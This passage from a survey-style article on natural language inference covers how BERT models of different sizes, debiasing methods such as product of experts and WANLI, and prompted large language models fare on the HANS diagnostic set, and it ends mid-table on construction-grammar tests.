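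They chose the 40-point threshold because it gave the highest bound, and choosing it this way inflates the result slightly. In their simulations, the inflation was about a tenth for this comparison, so 3.5% may be a more accurate bound. A looser calculation that treats all 50 models as independent gives 6% of examples decaying and 21% improving. Between base and large, at least 1.2% of examples decay, while average accuracy rises by 2.6 points.

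Gains and losses in accuracy on individual examples also tend to continue from one model size to the next. Among examples that BERT-medium gets right about equally often, those that improved more from mini to medium also tended to improve more from medium to large, with correlations of up to 0.33. We would not expect this correlation if the changes in accuracy came only from differences between random seeds.

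### What the decaying examples look like

A larger model will seem to get worse on an example if the official label is wrong and the model has learned to give the better answer. To check for this, the study's first author judged the labels of about 50 MNLI examples on which BERT-large scored at least 90 points lower than BERT-mini. These were mixed with about as many other examples, and the author did not know which were which.

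| Judgement of the label | Decaying examples | Other examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66% | 86% |
| Disputable but reasonable | 17% | 5% |
| Wrong | 9% | 5% |
| Unsure | 5% | 1% |

Bad labels explain some of the decay but not most of it. The second author repeated the check and reached the same conclusion. In one mislabeled example, the claim that an interest rate is the total amount of money borrowed is marked "entailment". The premise defines an interest rate correctly in many of the same words, so a small model may have agreed with the label because of word overlap. These extreme cases make up 0.91% of the dataset, and practically none of them are due to chance. If two thirds of them have sound labels, then on about 0.6% of MNLI, BERT-mini is almost always right and BERT-large almost always wrong for a reason other than bad labels or chance.

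Zhong and colleagues looked through the correctly labelled cases and found no pattern. Most of the examples they list have ordinary syntax, such as *He slowed* entailing *He stopped moving so quickly*, and *Impossible* entailing *Cannot be done*. One resembles HANS. In its premise, a character learns that he has cancer and then plans a show. The hypothesis reuses most of the words but puts the diagnosis after the show. One such case is no reason to think that decaying examples are mainly rare constructions. The estimates cover only ordinary test examples, although Zhong and colleagues also ran their MNLI models on HANS.

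A small model may get these examples right by using a cue that happens to give the right label, rather than by understanding them better than a larger model does. The larger model may have stopped relying on that cue without learning what should replace it. Nobody has tested this explanation on these examples.

### Fine-tuning noise and model size

For an example with instance accuracy *p*, the error rate is the sum of a steady part, called the squared bias, and the variance between runs:

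$$1-p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Zhong and colleagues divided the variance further into a part due to the pretraining seed and a part due to the fine-tuning seed. In percentage points of MNLI error, the averages are:

| Size | Squared bias | Pretraining variance | Fine-tuning variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 20.3 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| Small | 17.9 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| Medium | 15.7 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Base | 13.4 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
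| Large | 11.1 | 0.7 | 4.3 |

Fine-tuning variance rises with model size even though total error falls. It makes up 14% of the error of BERT-mini and 27% of the error of BERT-large. Higher accuracy limits how much predictions can vary, so Zhong and colleagues also compared examples with equal bias. Larger models still generally had more fine-tuning variance, with a few exceptions on the film reviews. A single run of a large model is therefore no more reliable as evidence about particular examples than a single run of a small one.

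How often runs agree also depends on the task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, pairs of RoBERTa-large runs agreed on an average of 98.1% of the film-review examples but only 71.8% of the examples in a small entailment dataset.

### New versions of a model

Users face the same problem when a developer replaces one version of a model with the next. A negative flip is an answer that was right before the update and wrong after it. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) counted negative flips on MNLI. Replacing BERT-base with BERT-large caused them on 3.95% of the examples, but just retraining BERT-base with a different seed caused them on 3.56%. Replacing BERT-base with RoBERTa-base caused them on 2.64%.

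They also replaced the new model with the majority vote of five runs, which removes much of its seed noise. Negative flips then fell to 1.66% for the retrained BERT-base but only to 3.24% for BERT-large. The gap of about 1.6 points probably reflects real differences between the two sizes and is consistent with the 1.2% minimum from the mixed groups.

Large language models that answer from a prompt need no fine-tuning, but their answers still vary. In *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), a median of 4.2% of test items switched between right and wrong when only the batch size (the number of prompts processed together) changed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that noise from varying answers to the same question usually exceeds noise from the choice of questions. Wang recommends averaging several answers to each question.

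Most counts of negative flips still use one answer per version. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They tested five updates on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The older versions solved between 43 and 125 problems, and the newer versions failed on 10 to 17 of the problems that their predecessors had solved. On multiple-choice questions, the flips were concentrated where the old model had been unsure, as expected if many of them were noise. On HumanEval, the old model's confidence predicted flips little better than chance, and no other signal worked for every task and update.

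In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) used ten answers per question on 2,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 306 questions becoming reliably better and 254 reliably worse. The test for "reliably" is lenient because it accepts a change of two right answers in ten, which would happen by chance about half the time on a question that both versions get right half the time. This matters less for Qwen, because the number of right answers changed by at least four in ten on 84% of the changed questions.

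The losses varied somewhat by subject, with Qwen 3 doing worse in law and Llama 3.1 doing worse in physics than Llama 3. Cacioli also repeated the Llama comparison using a single answer from each version. This missed 42% of the questions that repeated sampling classified as changed, and a quarter of the changes it found were unreliable.

Repeated answers remove the noise from sampling but not from training. Each version of Qwen is a single training run, so when a newer version does worse on a question, the cause could be the new design and data or the random seed. The drop affects users whatever its cause, but finding out whether newer methods make certain questions harder would require several training runs of each version, as Zhong and colleagues had.

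A stable average also doesn't show that individual answers are stable. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models grade how well passages answer search queries. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched human grades more often than version 3.1 but got wrong 5.7% of the grades that 3.1 had got right. To try to rule out noise, they ran several related Gemini models three times and found that the overall scores hardly changed. They would have needed to compare the individual grades, because BERT's overall accuracy is also steady while 8% of its answers change.

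*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) is the closest recent parallel to the comparison of BERT sizes. Models with up to 10 billion weights did better than much larger ones on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems. Asking for brief answers cut the gap on these problems from 44 to 15 points, which Hakim takes as evidence that the large models had made errors because they answered at length. That may be part of the explanation, but Hakim selected the problems because large models had done badly on them, and had no baseline like the mixed groups, so some of the improvement under the new prompt could be due to chance.

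## Training models to drop the heuristics

BERT-large and RoBERTa do better on HANS than BERT-base, but after ordinary training on MNLI they still fail on many of its constructions. Researchers have therefore tried to remove the heuristics directly, by adding examples on which the heuristics fail, changing the training objective, or replacing the training set. Most of these methods raise HANS scores, often with little loss of standard accuracy. A higher score may still mean only that a model has learned the HANS sentence patterns or has become more likely to answer "non-entailment". Accuracy on the entailed pairs, on constructions missing from the training data and on other diagnostic sets is better evidence that a model has dropped the heuristics.

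### Adding HANS-like examples

In 2019 McCoy and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, which was to train on examples like those in HANS. They generated 30,000 pairs from the same thirty subcases, excluding any pair already in HANS. They added these to the MNLI training set, making it about 8% larger, and retrained their four models.

| Model | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | MNLI before | MNLI after |
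|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 26% | 74% | 100% | 72.4% | 66.0% |
| ESIM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.3% | 77.6% |
| SPINN | 90% | 100% | 100% | 67.0% | 63.9% |
| BERT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.1% | 84.4% |

Accuracy on the entailed pairs stayed at 92% or more for every model. DA, which ignores word order, could not learn most of the overlap cases, but it did learn the constituent cases, which depend on single words such as *unless* and *probably*. BERT and ESIM lost no accuracy on the standard test set, but DA lost 6.4 points and SPINN lost 3.1.

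BERT's perfect scores could have come from memorising thirty templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments. In each, they left six subcases out of the added pairs and tested the models on those six. For seven constructions, they withheld the valid and the invalid pattern together. The table gives BERT's accuracy on these constructions after training on MNLI alone and after training with the other subcases added.

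| Withheld construction | Invalid, MNLI alone | Invalid, with additions | Valid, MNLI alone | Valid, with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (overlap) | 25% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Relative clause (overlap) | 18% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| Adverb such as *probably* or *certainly* | 8% | 84% | 100% | 96% |
| Clauses joined by *or* (invalid) or *and* (valid) | 1% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
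| Clause after a verb such as *say* or *remember* | 22% | 98% | 99% | 43% |
| Inside a clause with *unless* or *because* | 50% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Outside such a clause | 0% | 17% | 100% | 97% |

BERT learned to reject the invalid hypotheses while still accepting the valid ones in examples with prepositional phrases, relative clauses and adverbs, so it must have learned something more general than the templates. The perfect score on clauses with *unless* is misleading, because BERT also rejected 97% of the valid hypotheses taken from clauses with words like *because*.

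BERT failed to generalize between valid and invalid passives. When the added training examples included valid passives but no invalid ones, BERT still labeled every invalid passive "entailment". When they included invalid passives but no valid ones, its accuracy on valid passives fell from 100% to 0%, apparently because it had learned to answer "non-entailment" for any passive premise.

Across all the withheld subcases, BERT's mean accuracy rose from 12% to 56% on the invalid patterns and fell from 98% to 73% on the valid ones. The average of the two rose from 55% to 64%, compared with 100% when the added examples covered every subcase. Most of the original gain therefore depended on having examples of the same pattern.

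McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on sentence pairs that Dasgupta and colleagues built in 2018 using comparatives, which HANS does not contain. In a typical pair, the premise is that the cat is not more nasty than the dog, and the hypothesis is the same sentence with the animals swapped. The additions raised accuracy on the invalid pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Accuracy on the valid pairs stayed at 100%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose more on short sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

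### Swapping subjects and objects

Min and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish between two explanations for BERT's failures on HANS. Under the "missed connection" hypothesis, pretraining taught BERT the relevant syntax, but training on MNLI did too little to make BERT use it. If so, adding a few examples of one construction to the training data should be enough, and the benefit should extend to other constructions. Under the "representational inadequacy" hypothesis, BERT's representations lack the necessary syntactic information, so BERT should need many examples of each construction.

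"Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" (Min et al., 2020) made its training examples from MNLI sentences instead of templates. A program took a sentence such as *This small collection contains 16 El Grecos* as the premise and swapped its subject and object to make the hypothesis, *16 El Grecos contain this small collection*. Every such pair was labeled "neutral". Some of the swapped sentences were odd, such as *A lot of noise made the carriage*. Some labels were also doubtful, because the hypothesis can follow from the premise even after the swap. For example, if a buyer met a seller, the seller also met the buyer.

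Min and colleagues added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI and trained 15 models for each number. They compared these models with the hundred ordinary BERT runs. MNLI accuracy was 84% in every condition. The table gives mean accuracy on the lexical overlap constructions that occur in both halves of HANS.

| Construction | Invalid, no additions | Invalid, 405 added | Invalid, 1,215 added | Valid, no additions | Valid, 1,215 added |
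|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 41% | 81% | 89% | 100% | 86% |
| Relative clause | 33% | 77% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Conjunction | 45% | 69% | 81% | 83% | 66% |
| Passive | 1% | 29% | 13% | 100% | 67% |

Accuracy on HANS's own subject-object swaps rose from 19% to 53% with 101 added examples and to 100% with 405. Such small additions can have a large effect partly because MNLI has little evidence of this kind.

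The gains on relative clauses and prepositional phrases support the missed connection hypothesis, because the added examples were designed to teach only the swap. With 1,215 additions, average accuracy across the valid and invalid halves rose from 66% to 86% for relative clauses and from 70.5% to 87.5% for prepositional phrases, so the gains reflect more than an increased tendency to answer "non-entailment". As a control, Min and colleagues added pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels, which brought no significant improvement.

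For passives, the same average fell from 50.5% to 40%. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining may not have given it a strong enough representation of passives. A simpler explanation also fits the errors. BERT may have partly learned to reject hypotheses that reverse the order of two nouns. The nouns change places in valid HANS passives, such as the premise *The authors were supported by the tourists* with the hypothesis *The tourists supported the authors*, and keep their order in invalid ones. BERT must have learned more than this rule, because the nouns also keep their order in many of the invalid relative clauses that it came to reject.

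Accuracy on invalid passives was only 1% after 1,215 passive sentences were added to the training data, compared with 13% after adding the same number of swaps. The passive sentences may have taught BERT to use word order only when a marker such as *by* is present, but that would not explain the low accuracy on invalid passives.

The swaps helped much less with the other two heuristics. Mean accuracy on subsequence pairs rose from 5% to 23% when the hypothesis was not entailed, but fell from 99% to 85% when it was. In one subcase, BERT went from rejecting 2% to rejecting half of the hypotheses like *The managers heard the secretary* when the premise was *The managers heard the secretary resigned*. Accuracy on constituent pairs hardly changed. BERT still accepted nearly every hypothesis taken from the main clause of a sentence with *unless* or from one side of *or*.

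### Simple sentences

Adding training examples can also repair failures on sentences much simpler than those in HANS. *Simple but Challenging* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on Simple Pair, a set of neutral pairs of short sentences built from templates about fruits, animals, people and objects. After training on MNLI or SNLI, the models scored below 28.3% on single sentences and below 35.4% on sentences with two joined clauses.

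The models make different errors on the two groups. With single sentences, they judged that *The apple is expensive* contradicts *The banana is expensive*. This is partly because they learned from SNLI labels, which assume that both sentences describe the same scene. Five annotators who checked a sample without that assumption mostly chose "neutral".

The errors on joined clauses are harder to excuse. BERT and RoBERTa predicted that a premise about an expensive apple and a sweet orange entailed that the apple was sweet. They attached the adjective to the wrong noun, much as they confuse subjects and objects in HANS.

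Luo and colleagues then added 6,000 similar training examples, equal to about 1.5% of MNLI or 1% of SNLI, split evenly among the three labels. Accuracy on Simple Pair rose to nearly 100%, while standard accuracy stayed high and improved for some of the larger models. By the logic of inoculation, such a quick recovery suggests a gap in the original training data.

To see whether the retrained models had only learned the templates, the researchers built a second set, Extended Pair, from MNLI and SNLI sentences. In one part, each premise joined two unrelated sentences, and the hypothesis attached the subject of one to the predicate of the other. The ordinary models got more than 85% of these pairs wrong, and retraining improved every model, by up to 56.9 points. In the other part, which paired premises with random hypotheses, most models improved but a few of the smaller ones got worse.

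Scores on the subsequence and constituent groups of HANS also generally rose, by up to 13.3 points. Extended Pair is weaker evidence than HANS because it also consists of neutral pairs, so any model that answers "neutral" more often will score higher on it. The additions had balanced labels, which should limit that effect.

### Discounting what a shortcut already predicts

Adding examples requires someone to write or generate them. An alternative is to keep the data and reduce the reward for learning a shortcut. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang first train a weak "bias-only" model that receives too little information to do the task properly, such as the hypothesis alone. They then freeze this model and train the main model alongside it. For each label *k*, training uses the product of the two models' probabilities, rescaled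 to add up to 1:

$$p_{\text{joint}}(k) = \frac{p_{\text{bias}}(k)\,p_{\text{main}}(k)}{\sum_j p_{\text{bias}}(j)\,p_{\text{main}}(j)} .$$

In the product-of-experts method, training adjusts only the main model to maximize the joint probability of the correct label. The main model then runs alone at test time.

Suppose the hypothesis repeats words from the premise, and the bias-only model gives 90% to entailment and 5% to each of the other labels. The main model gives 60%, 20% and 20%. The products are 0.54, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.56, so the joint probability of entailment is 0.54 / 0.56, or 96.4%.

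The training algorithm uses the gradient to change the main model's scores. If the pair is an entailment, the gradient pushes the entailment score up by one minus the predicted probability of entailment. Otherwise, it pushes that score down by the predicted probability. Ordinary training uses the main model's probability, and the product of experts uses the joint probability.

| Push on the entailment score | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
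|---|---|---|
| Up, from one entailed pair | 0.40 | 0.036 |
| Down, from one non-entailed pair | 0.60 | 0.964 |
| Up, from 2,158 entailed pairs | 863 | 77 |
| Down, from 261 non-entailed pairs | 157 | 252 |

The last two rows apply these invented probabilities to the numbers of fully overlapping pairs in MNLI. In ordinary training, the entailed pairs outweigh the exceptions by more than five to one. With the product of experts, the shortcut already accounts for the entailed pairs, so they contribute little, and the exceptions outweigh them.

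When the bias-only model is certain and correct, the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing from the example. When the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, training proceeds as usual. If the shortcut worked on every training example, there would be no gradient left to train the main model, and only new data could help.

He, Zha and Wang tried three bias-only models. One received only the hypothesis, and one received the words of both sentences without their order. The third used hand-chosen features, including word overlap, negation and the difference in length. The table gives BERT's accuracy on MNLI and its F1 scores on the diagnostic sets. The last column gives results on the test by Naik and colleagues that adds *and true is true* to the hypothesis.

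| Bias-only model | MNLI accuracy | HANS non-entailment F1: overlap | HANS non-entailment F1: subsequence | HANS non-entailment F1: constituent | Word overlap test: entailment F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 84.5% | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 | 19.2 |
| Hypothesis only | 84.3% | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 | 27.5 |
| Unordered words | 82.1% | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 | 18.3 |
| Hand-chosen features | 81.7% | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 | 15.0 |

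All three versions did much better than ordinary training on HANS, but the gains hardly carried over to the word overlap test. The hand-chosen features gave the best overall result on HANS but lowered the word overlap score. The added phrases may affect a model in ways unrelated to overlap. Weaker networks also lost more accuracy on MNLI with the method. DA's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 58.8% with the hand-chosen features.

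The hypothesis-only version scored highest on the overlap pairs, which is puzzling because its bias-only model has no information about overlap. Longer training could be part of the reason, because BERT made eight passes over the data with the product of experts and only four without it. Tu and colleagues found that accuracy on HANS keeps rising until about the tenth pass. Chance could also have contributed, since scores on these pairs vary so much between seeds.

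A cruder method is to delete every training example that the bias-only model gets right and train on the rest. With the hand-chosen features, this lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy to 51.7% and made it reject most valid HANS hypotheses. Easy examples evidently teach a model something useful, so it is better to give them less weight than to remove them.

Min and colleagues collected HANS accuracies for several methods, all based on BERT:

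| Training method | Overall | Entailed | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57% | 98% | 28% | 5% | 13% |
| 1,215 subject-object swaps | 62% | 86% | 73% | 23% | 18% |
| Product of experts, hand-chosen features | 66% | 75% | 71% | 41% | 61% |
| Extra weight on difficult examples | 74% | 87% | 82% | 41% | 61% |

The last method, by Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues (2019), has the best overall score, although it gives extra weight to hard-to-learn training examples rather than to those that break a named shortcut. Giving a model information about sentence structure has helped less. Pang, Lin and Smith (2019) built a network that takes input from a pretrained parser, but it scored only 7%, 7% and 13% on the three non-entailed groups. HUBERT, a syntax-aware version of BERT, scored 70% on the overlap group but only 4%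 and 11% on the other two.

### Shortcuts found automatically

The product of experts requires someone to guess the shortcut in advance. Ravuru and Srivastava automated this step in 2026 with UNMASK, a system that prompts GPT-4o with unlabelled training examples to propose superficial patterns, each written as a line of code that can check any sentence pair. On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and ten remained after statistical tests and the removal of duplicates. These include an overlap of more than half of the words, a negation in the hypothesis, and a hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise.

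A pattern may predict the label in the data without influencing a model, so UNMASK tests each pattern with GPT-4o's rewrites, as it does for word overlap. Nine of the ten patterns affected BERT and six affected RoBERTa. The pattern most strongly associated with its label has *always* or *every* in the premise and *never* or *no* in the hypothesis. The test did not detect an effect of this pattern on either model, but it had only 27 usable rewrites.

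Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns in several training methods. The method with the best overall HANS score uses the product of experts and gives extra weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. The table gives means over three seeds, with standard deviations in brackets. The entailed scores are calculated from the other columns.

| Model and training | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | Entailed | Overall |
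|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 9.5% (9.8) | 1.4% (1.2) | 5.3% (0.9) | 99% | 52.4% |
| BERT, product of experts | 54.3% (18.9) | 15.3% (2.7) | 29.0% (1.9) | 95% | 63.8% |
| BERT, with extra weighting | 55.5% (18.5) | 19.3% (5.3) | 34.7% (0.9) | 93% | 65.0% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 80.5% (5.5) | 30.2% (6.7) | 40.7% (4.4) | 98% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa, with extra weighting | 90.2% (3.4) | 39.8% (6.8) | 55.2% (3.8) | 95% | 78.6% |

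Both versions of the product of experts kept BERT's MNLI accuracy within 1.2 points of ordinary training, but the best version still accepted about 80% of the invalid subsequences and 65% of the invalid constituents. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa without any debiasing raised the overall score by 22 points, while the best debiasing method raised BERT's score by 13.

Results vary widely between seeds. With the plain product of experts, the three BERT models scored 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4% on the overlap pairs. The improvement over ordinary training is too large to be due to chance, but three runs are not enough to show whether the extra weighting helps on these pairs. The paper also states that accuracy on the entailed pairs stays above 97% for all methods except one, but its figures imply about 93% for the best method on BERT.

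Some other methods did better on single groups but lost more accuracy elsewhere. LEACE, which erases the directions in BERT's internal representation that correspond to the patterns, reached 35.8% on subsequences, with a standard deviation of 25.5 points. It lowered MNLI accuracy by about 15 points and made BERT reject more than a quarter of the valid HANS hypotheses. Giving more weight to examples that an ordinary model gets wrong raised the subsequence score to 25.5% but lowered SNLI accuracy from 80.1% to 75.4%.

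The best method's gains show little sign of extending beyond HANS. BERT's accuracy on SNLI was 80.0% with the method and 80.1% without it. On Adversarial NLI, a test whose writers tried to fool existing models, BERT trained with the plain product of experts scored between 23% and 30% in the three rounds, below the 33% expected from guessing. On a different task, detecting toxic comments, the methods ranked in nearly the reverse order.

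Ravuru and Srivastava replaced the UNMASK patterns with ten single words chosen by PMI, which contain no information about overlap. With one seed, the product of experts still raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs to about 40%. As with the hypothesis-only model, the method's effect on HANS therefore does not depend entirely on identifying the right shortcut.

### Rebuilding the training data

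Language models can now write examples that crowd workers tend not to. One kind is the counterfactual, a small edit to an existing pair that changes the label. In a December 2025 study, Román Jaimes identified suspicious word pairs and then had a language model edit premises in this way. If the words that hint at the label stay in the hypothesis while the label changes, a model cannot label both versions correctly from those words alone. The tests used SNLI and a small network, so they concern word cues more than syntax.

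Ravuru and Srivastava chose not to train on their own counterfactuals. They cite a finding by Joshi and He (2022) that the benefit of such examples depends on the kind of edit, and they warn that the edits can introduce new patterns into the data.

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) built a new training set, *WANLI*, instead. They began with MNLI examples on which RoBERTa-large's predictions had varied during training, because the usual shortcuts are more likely to fail on such examples. For each one, they found four others with the same label that the model represented similarly, and gave all five to GPT-3 to imitate. For example, when the starting example was an MNLI pair about a 5 percent chance of a part being free of defects, GPT-3 produced a premise saying that 1 percent of the seats were vacant and a hypothesis saying that 99 percent were occupied.

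The researchers kept the half of the new pairs on which RoBERTa's predictions had varied most between passes. Two crowd workers then labelled each pair and could revise or reject it. This left 107,885 pairs, of which the workers had revised only 3.5%.

Liu and colleagues compared training sets by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on each. Two of the sets in the table add other machine-made examples to MNLI. One adds pairs with high word overlap, which Tailor creates by editing SNLI hypotheses. The other adds Z-Aug, a set of generated pairs filtered to weaken known cues. "Diagnostics" is a hand-built test of many linguistic phenomena.

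| Training data | Pairs | HANS | Adversarial NLI | Diagnostics | WANLI test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 78.1% | 32.4% | 68.5% | 64.6% |
| MNLI and Tailor | 485,000 | 79.0% | 32.9% | 67.8% | 64.3% |
| MNLI and Z-Aug | 754,000 | 80.5% | 33.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% |
| MNLI and WANLI | 496,000 | 82.0% | 36.8% | 71.6% | 75.3% |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.3% | 41.1% | 72.7% | 75.4% |

WANLI was not built from the HANS templates or designed to address word overlap, but training on it still raised HANS accuracy by 11 points. If the models got all the entailed pairs right, accuracy on the non-entailed ones rose from about 56% to 79%. The gains also extended to a wider range of tests than those from the other methods. Training on WANLI alone beat training on MNLI alone on all eight outside test sets, including tests made from question-answering and fact-checking data.

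Training on MNLI and WANLI together lost nearly two thirds of the gain on HANS from training on WANLI alone. The combined set contains all the WANLI examples, so the many easy MNLI pairs must have weakened their effect. More data did not help either, as a model trained on 943,000 pairs from MNLI, SNLI and Adversarial NLI reached only 78.7% on HANS.

WANLI also contains cues that help predict its labels. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on a balanced version, compared with 49.6% on a sample of MNLI of the same size. But a classifier that saw only the premise reached 42.9% on WANLI, whereas the premise alone doesn't help predict the label in MNLI because each premise appears with all three labels. Words such as *second* and *was* also correlate with particular labels in WANLI, for no obvious reason. Liu and colleagues could not afford to rebuild the dataset with individual steps left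 out, so it remains unclear how much of the improvement came from the choice of difficult examples, GPT-3's more varied sentences or the filtering.

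## Large language models and rare constructions

A large language model can do NLI without fine-tuning on labelled pairs. The user describes the task in a prompt, lists the possible labels, and may add a few solved examples. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, or zero-shot prompting if there are no examples. The model's weights do not change, so at this stage it cannot learn a shortcut from the overlapping entailments in MNLI.

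It may have learned one earlier, however. During pretraining, a model gets far more practice with common constructions than with rare ones. Developers also train chat models on large collections of tasks, which may include NLI data. Solved examples in the prompt could have an effect too. Rajaee and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT on just 32 labelled pairs made it accept nearly every HANS hypothesis, although fine-tuning on examples differs from putting them in a prompt.

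### Prompted models on HANS

*Lost in Inference* tested six base models, which are pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. Three were versions of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three were from Mistral. Each prompt listed the labels as lettered options, and the model's answer was the letter it gave the highest probability.

Without solved examples, the models did poorly on HANS, but also on MNLI and SNLI, so the low HANS scores are weak evidence of a problem with syntax in particular. Adding one example improved the results greatly, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. With examples, larger models did better than smaller ones, and the best scored well above 70% on HANS. These are overall accuracies, so they do not show how many of the remaining errors came from accepting invalid hypotheses.

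The ability seems to emerge late in pretraining. The researchers also trained two Llama-style models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested them during training with four examples in the prompt. The model with 8 billion weights never rose above chance on HANS, MNLI or SNLI. The one with 70 billion did, but its HANS accuracy rose less steadily than its MNLI accuracy. Kendall's rank correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1, between a checkpoint's position in training and its score was 0.57 for HANS and 0.77 for MNLI. Zhou and colleagues had seen similar instability on some diagnostic sets when they fine-tuned much smaller models.

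The standard test has also become harder to interpret for the strongest of these models. The researchers read 40 MNLI pairs on which the largest Llama model's label differed from the official one, and found some ambiguity in every pair. In one, the premise is *I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's*, and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like working on Liddy's campaign the best. The official label is "neutral", but the model answered "entailment". Of 100 annotators, 66 agreed with the model and 32 with the official label. About 1,500 MNLI pairs have such annotations, and the majority disagrees with the official label on 32% of them. Switching to the majority label raised the largest model's accuracy on these pairs from 64.0% to 69.7%. A small difference in MNLI accuracy between two strong models may therefore reflect how they resolve ambiguous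 sentences. HANS has less of this problem because its sentences are simple and its labels follow from the templates.

Small models still do badly on HANS. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, used the same prompts and examples to test Gemma 3 1B, an instruction-tuned Google model with a billion parameters. It scored 52.3%, barely above chance.

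Kumon and Yanaka then tried to improve the score by changing the model's internal processing. They mainly studied sentences such as *The man knows who the teacher liked*, where *who* is the object of *liked* but comes before it. Linguists call this link a filler-gap dependency, and relative clauses contain it too. To find the parts of a network that handle it, they ran a model on two sentences that differed in one word, such as *who* and *that*. They copied the output of one component from the first run into the second and measured how much the model's next-word prediction changed. In Pythia 1B, another small model, most of the effect came from three attention heads, which are components that pass information from one word to another. The same three heads mattered in all seven filler-gap constructions they tested, and Gemma had a similar shared mechanism.

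On HANS, multiplying the output of Gemma's filler-gap heads by a constant gave an accuracy of 51.6% at 0.8 times the normal strength, 53.5% at 1.2 times and 54.9% at 1.5 times. Because these are overall scores, the gain suggests that Gemma distinguished valid from invalid hypotheses slightly better. But this was one run of one model, and it included no comparison with amplifying unrelated heads. Even at the best setting, Gemma scored below the average of about 57% for BERT after ordinary fine-tuning.

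### Contamination

HANS has been public since 2019, so a recent model's pretraining data may include its examples and their labels. *Lost in Inference* looked for such contamination in the training text of the two models built from scratch. For each test example, the researchers calculated the share of tokens that fell within an eight-token sequence also found in the training text. They then compared accuracy on the whole test with accuracy on the examples that seemed uncontaminated.

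They found little or no overlap between HANS and the training text. Large parts of MNLI and SNLI did overlap with it, probably because their premises come from public sources, but the overlap did not raise the scores.

The result for HANS is reassuring about copied examples, but the search has limits. Many HANS sentences are very short. *The judge called the lawyer* has only five words, so a match of eight tokens would have to extend beyond it. More importantly, a model can learn the HANS templates without encountering any HANS example, as BERT did when McCoy and colleagues trained it on new pairs from the same templates. A search for copied text would not detect this. The search also covered only one collection of text, so it cannot rule out copied examples in the training data of models whose developers keep that data private.

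A high HANS score from a recent model is therefore weaker evidence than the same score would have been in 2019, but a low score is still informative because contamination would normally raise it.

### Sentences that look alike

New test sentences avoid part of this problem. In *Beyond Memorization*, Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025) built an NLI test from 534 pairs using ideas from construction grammar, a family of linguistic theories in which a sentence pattern can carry a meaning of its own. In *He hammered the metal flat*, the pattern of verb, object and adjective, called the resultative construction, conveys that the hammering made the metal flat. People understand this construction even with a verb that rarely occurs in it, as in *The jackhammer pounded us deaf*.

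The first 435 pairs test whether models understand eight familiar constructions when the words in them are unusual. The premises come from collections of real text, and templates turn each premise into a hypothesis about the construction's meaning. For example, the hypothesis that the hammering did not make the metal flat contradicts the sentence about the metal.

The other 99 pairs use sentences that have the same surface pattern as one of the familiar constructions but a different meaning. In *A famous emperor buried scholars alive*, the adjective describes the scholars' state during the burial, which did not bring them to life. Five of the eight constructions have such a look-alike:

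| Familiar construction | Look-alike |
|---|---|
| *I brushed my hair smooth* (brushing made it smooth) | *A famous emperor buried scholars alive* (they were already alive) |
| *Marco grabbed at the ladder railing* (the railing is the target) | *Other units exploded at this complex* (the complex is the place) |
| *We exported nickel to the United States* (the nickel moved there) | *I introduced her to my boss* (nothing is sent to the boss) |
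| *The 23 scrambled to the rear of the sub* (they moved there) | *They're listening to the same podcast* (nobody moves) |
| *Samsung flooded the market with advertising* (the market now contains it) | *I use a mouse with my left hand* (the hand does the work) |

Scivetti and colleagues tested five models from 2024, including o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The table shows accuracy with no solved examples and with three examples from the set of familiar constructions.

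| Model | Familiar, no examples | Familiar, three examples | Look-alikes, no examples | Look-alikes, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 79% | 26% | 31% |
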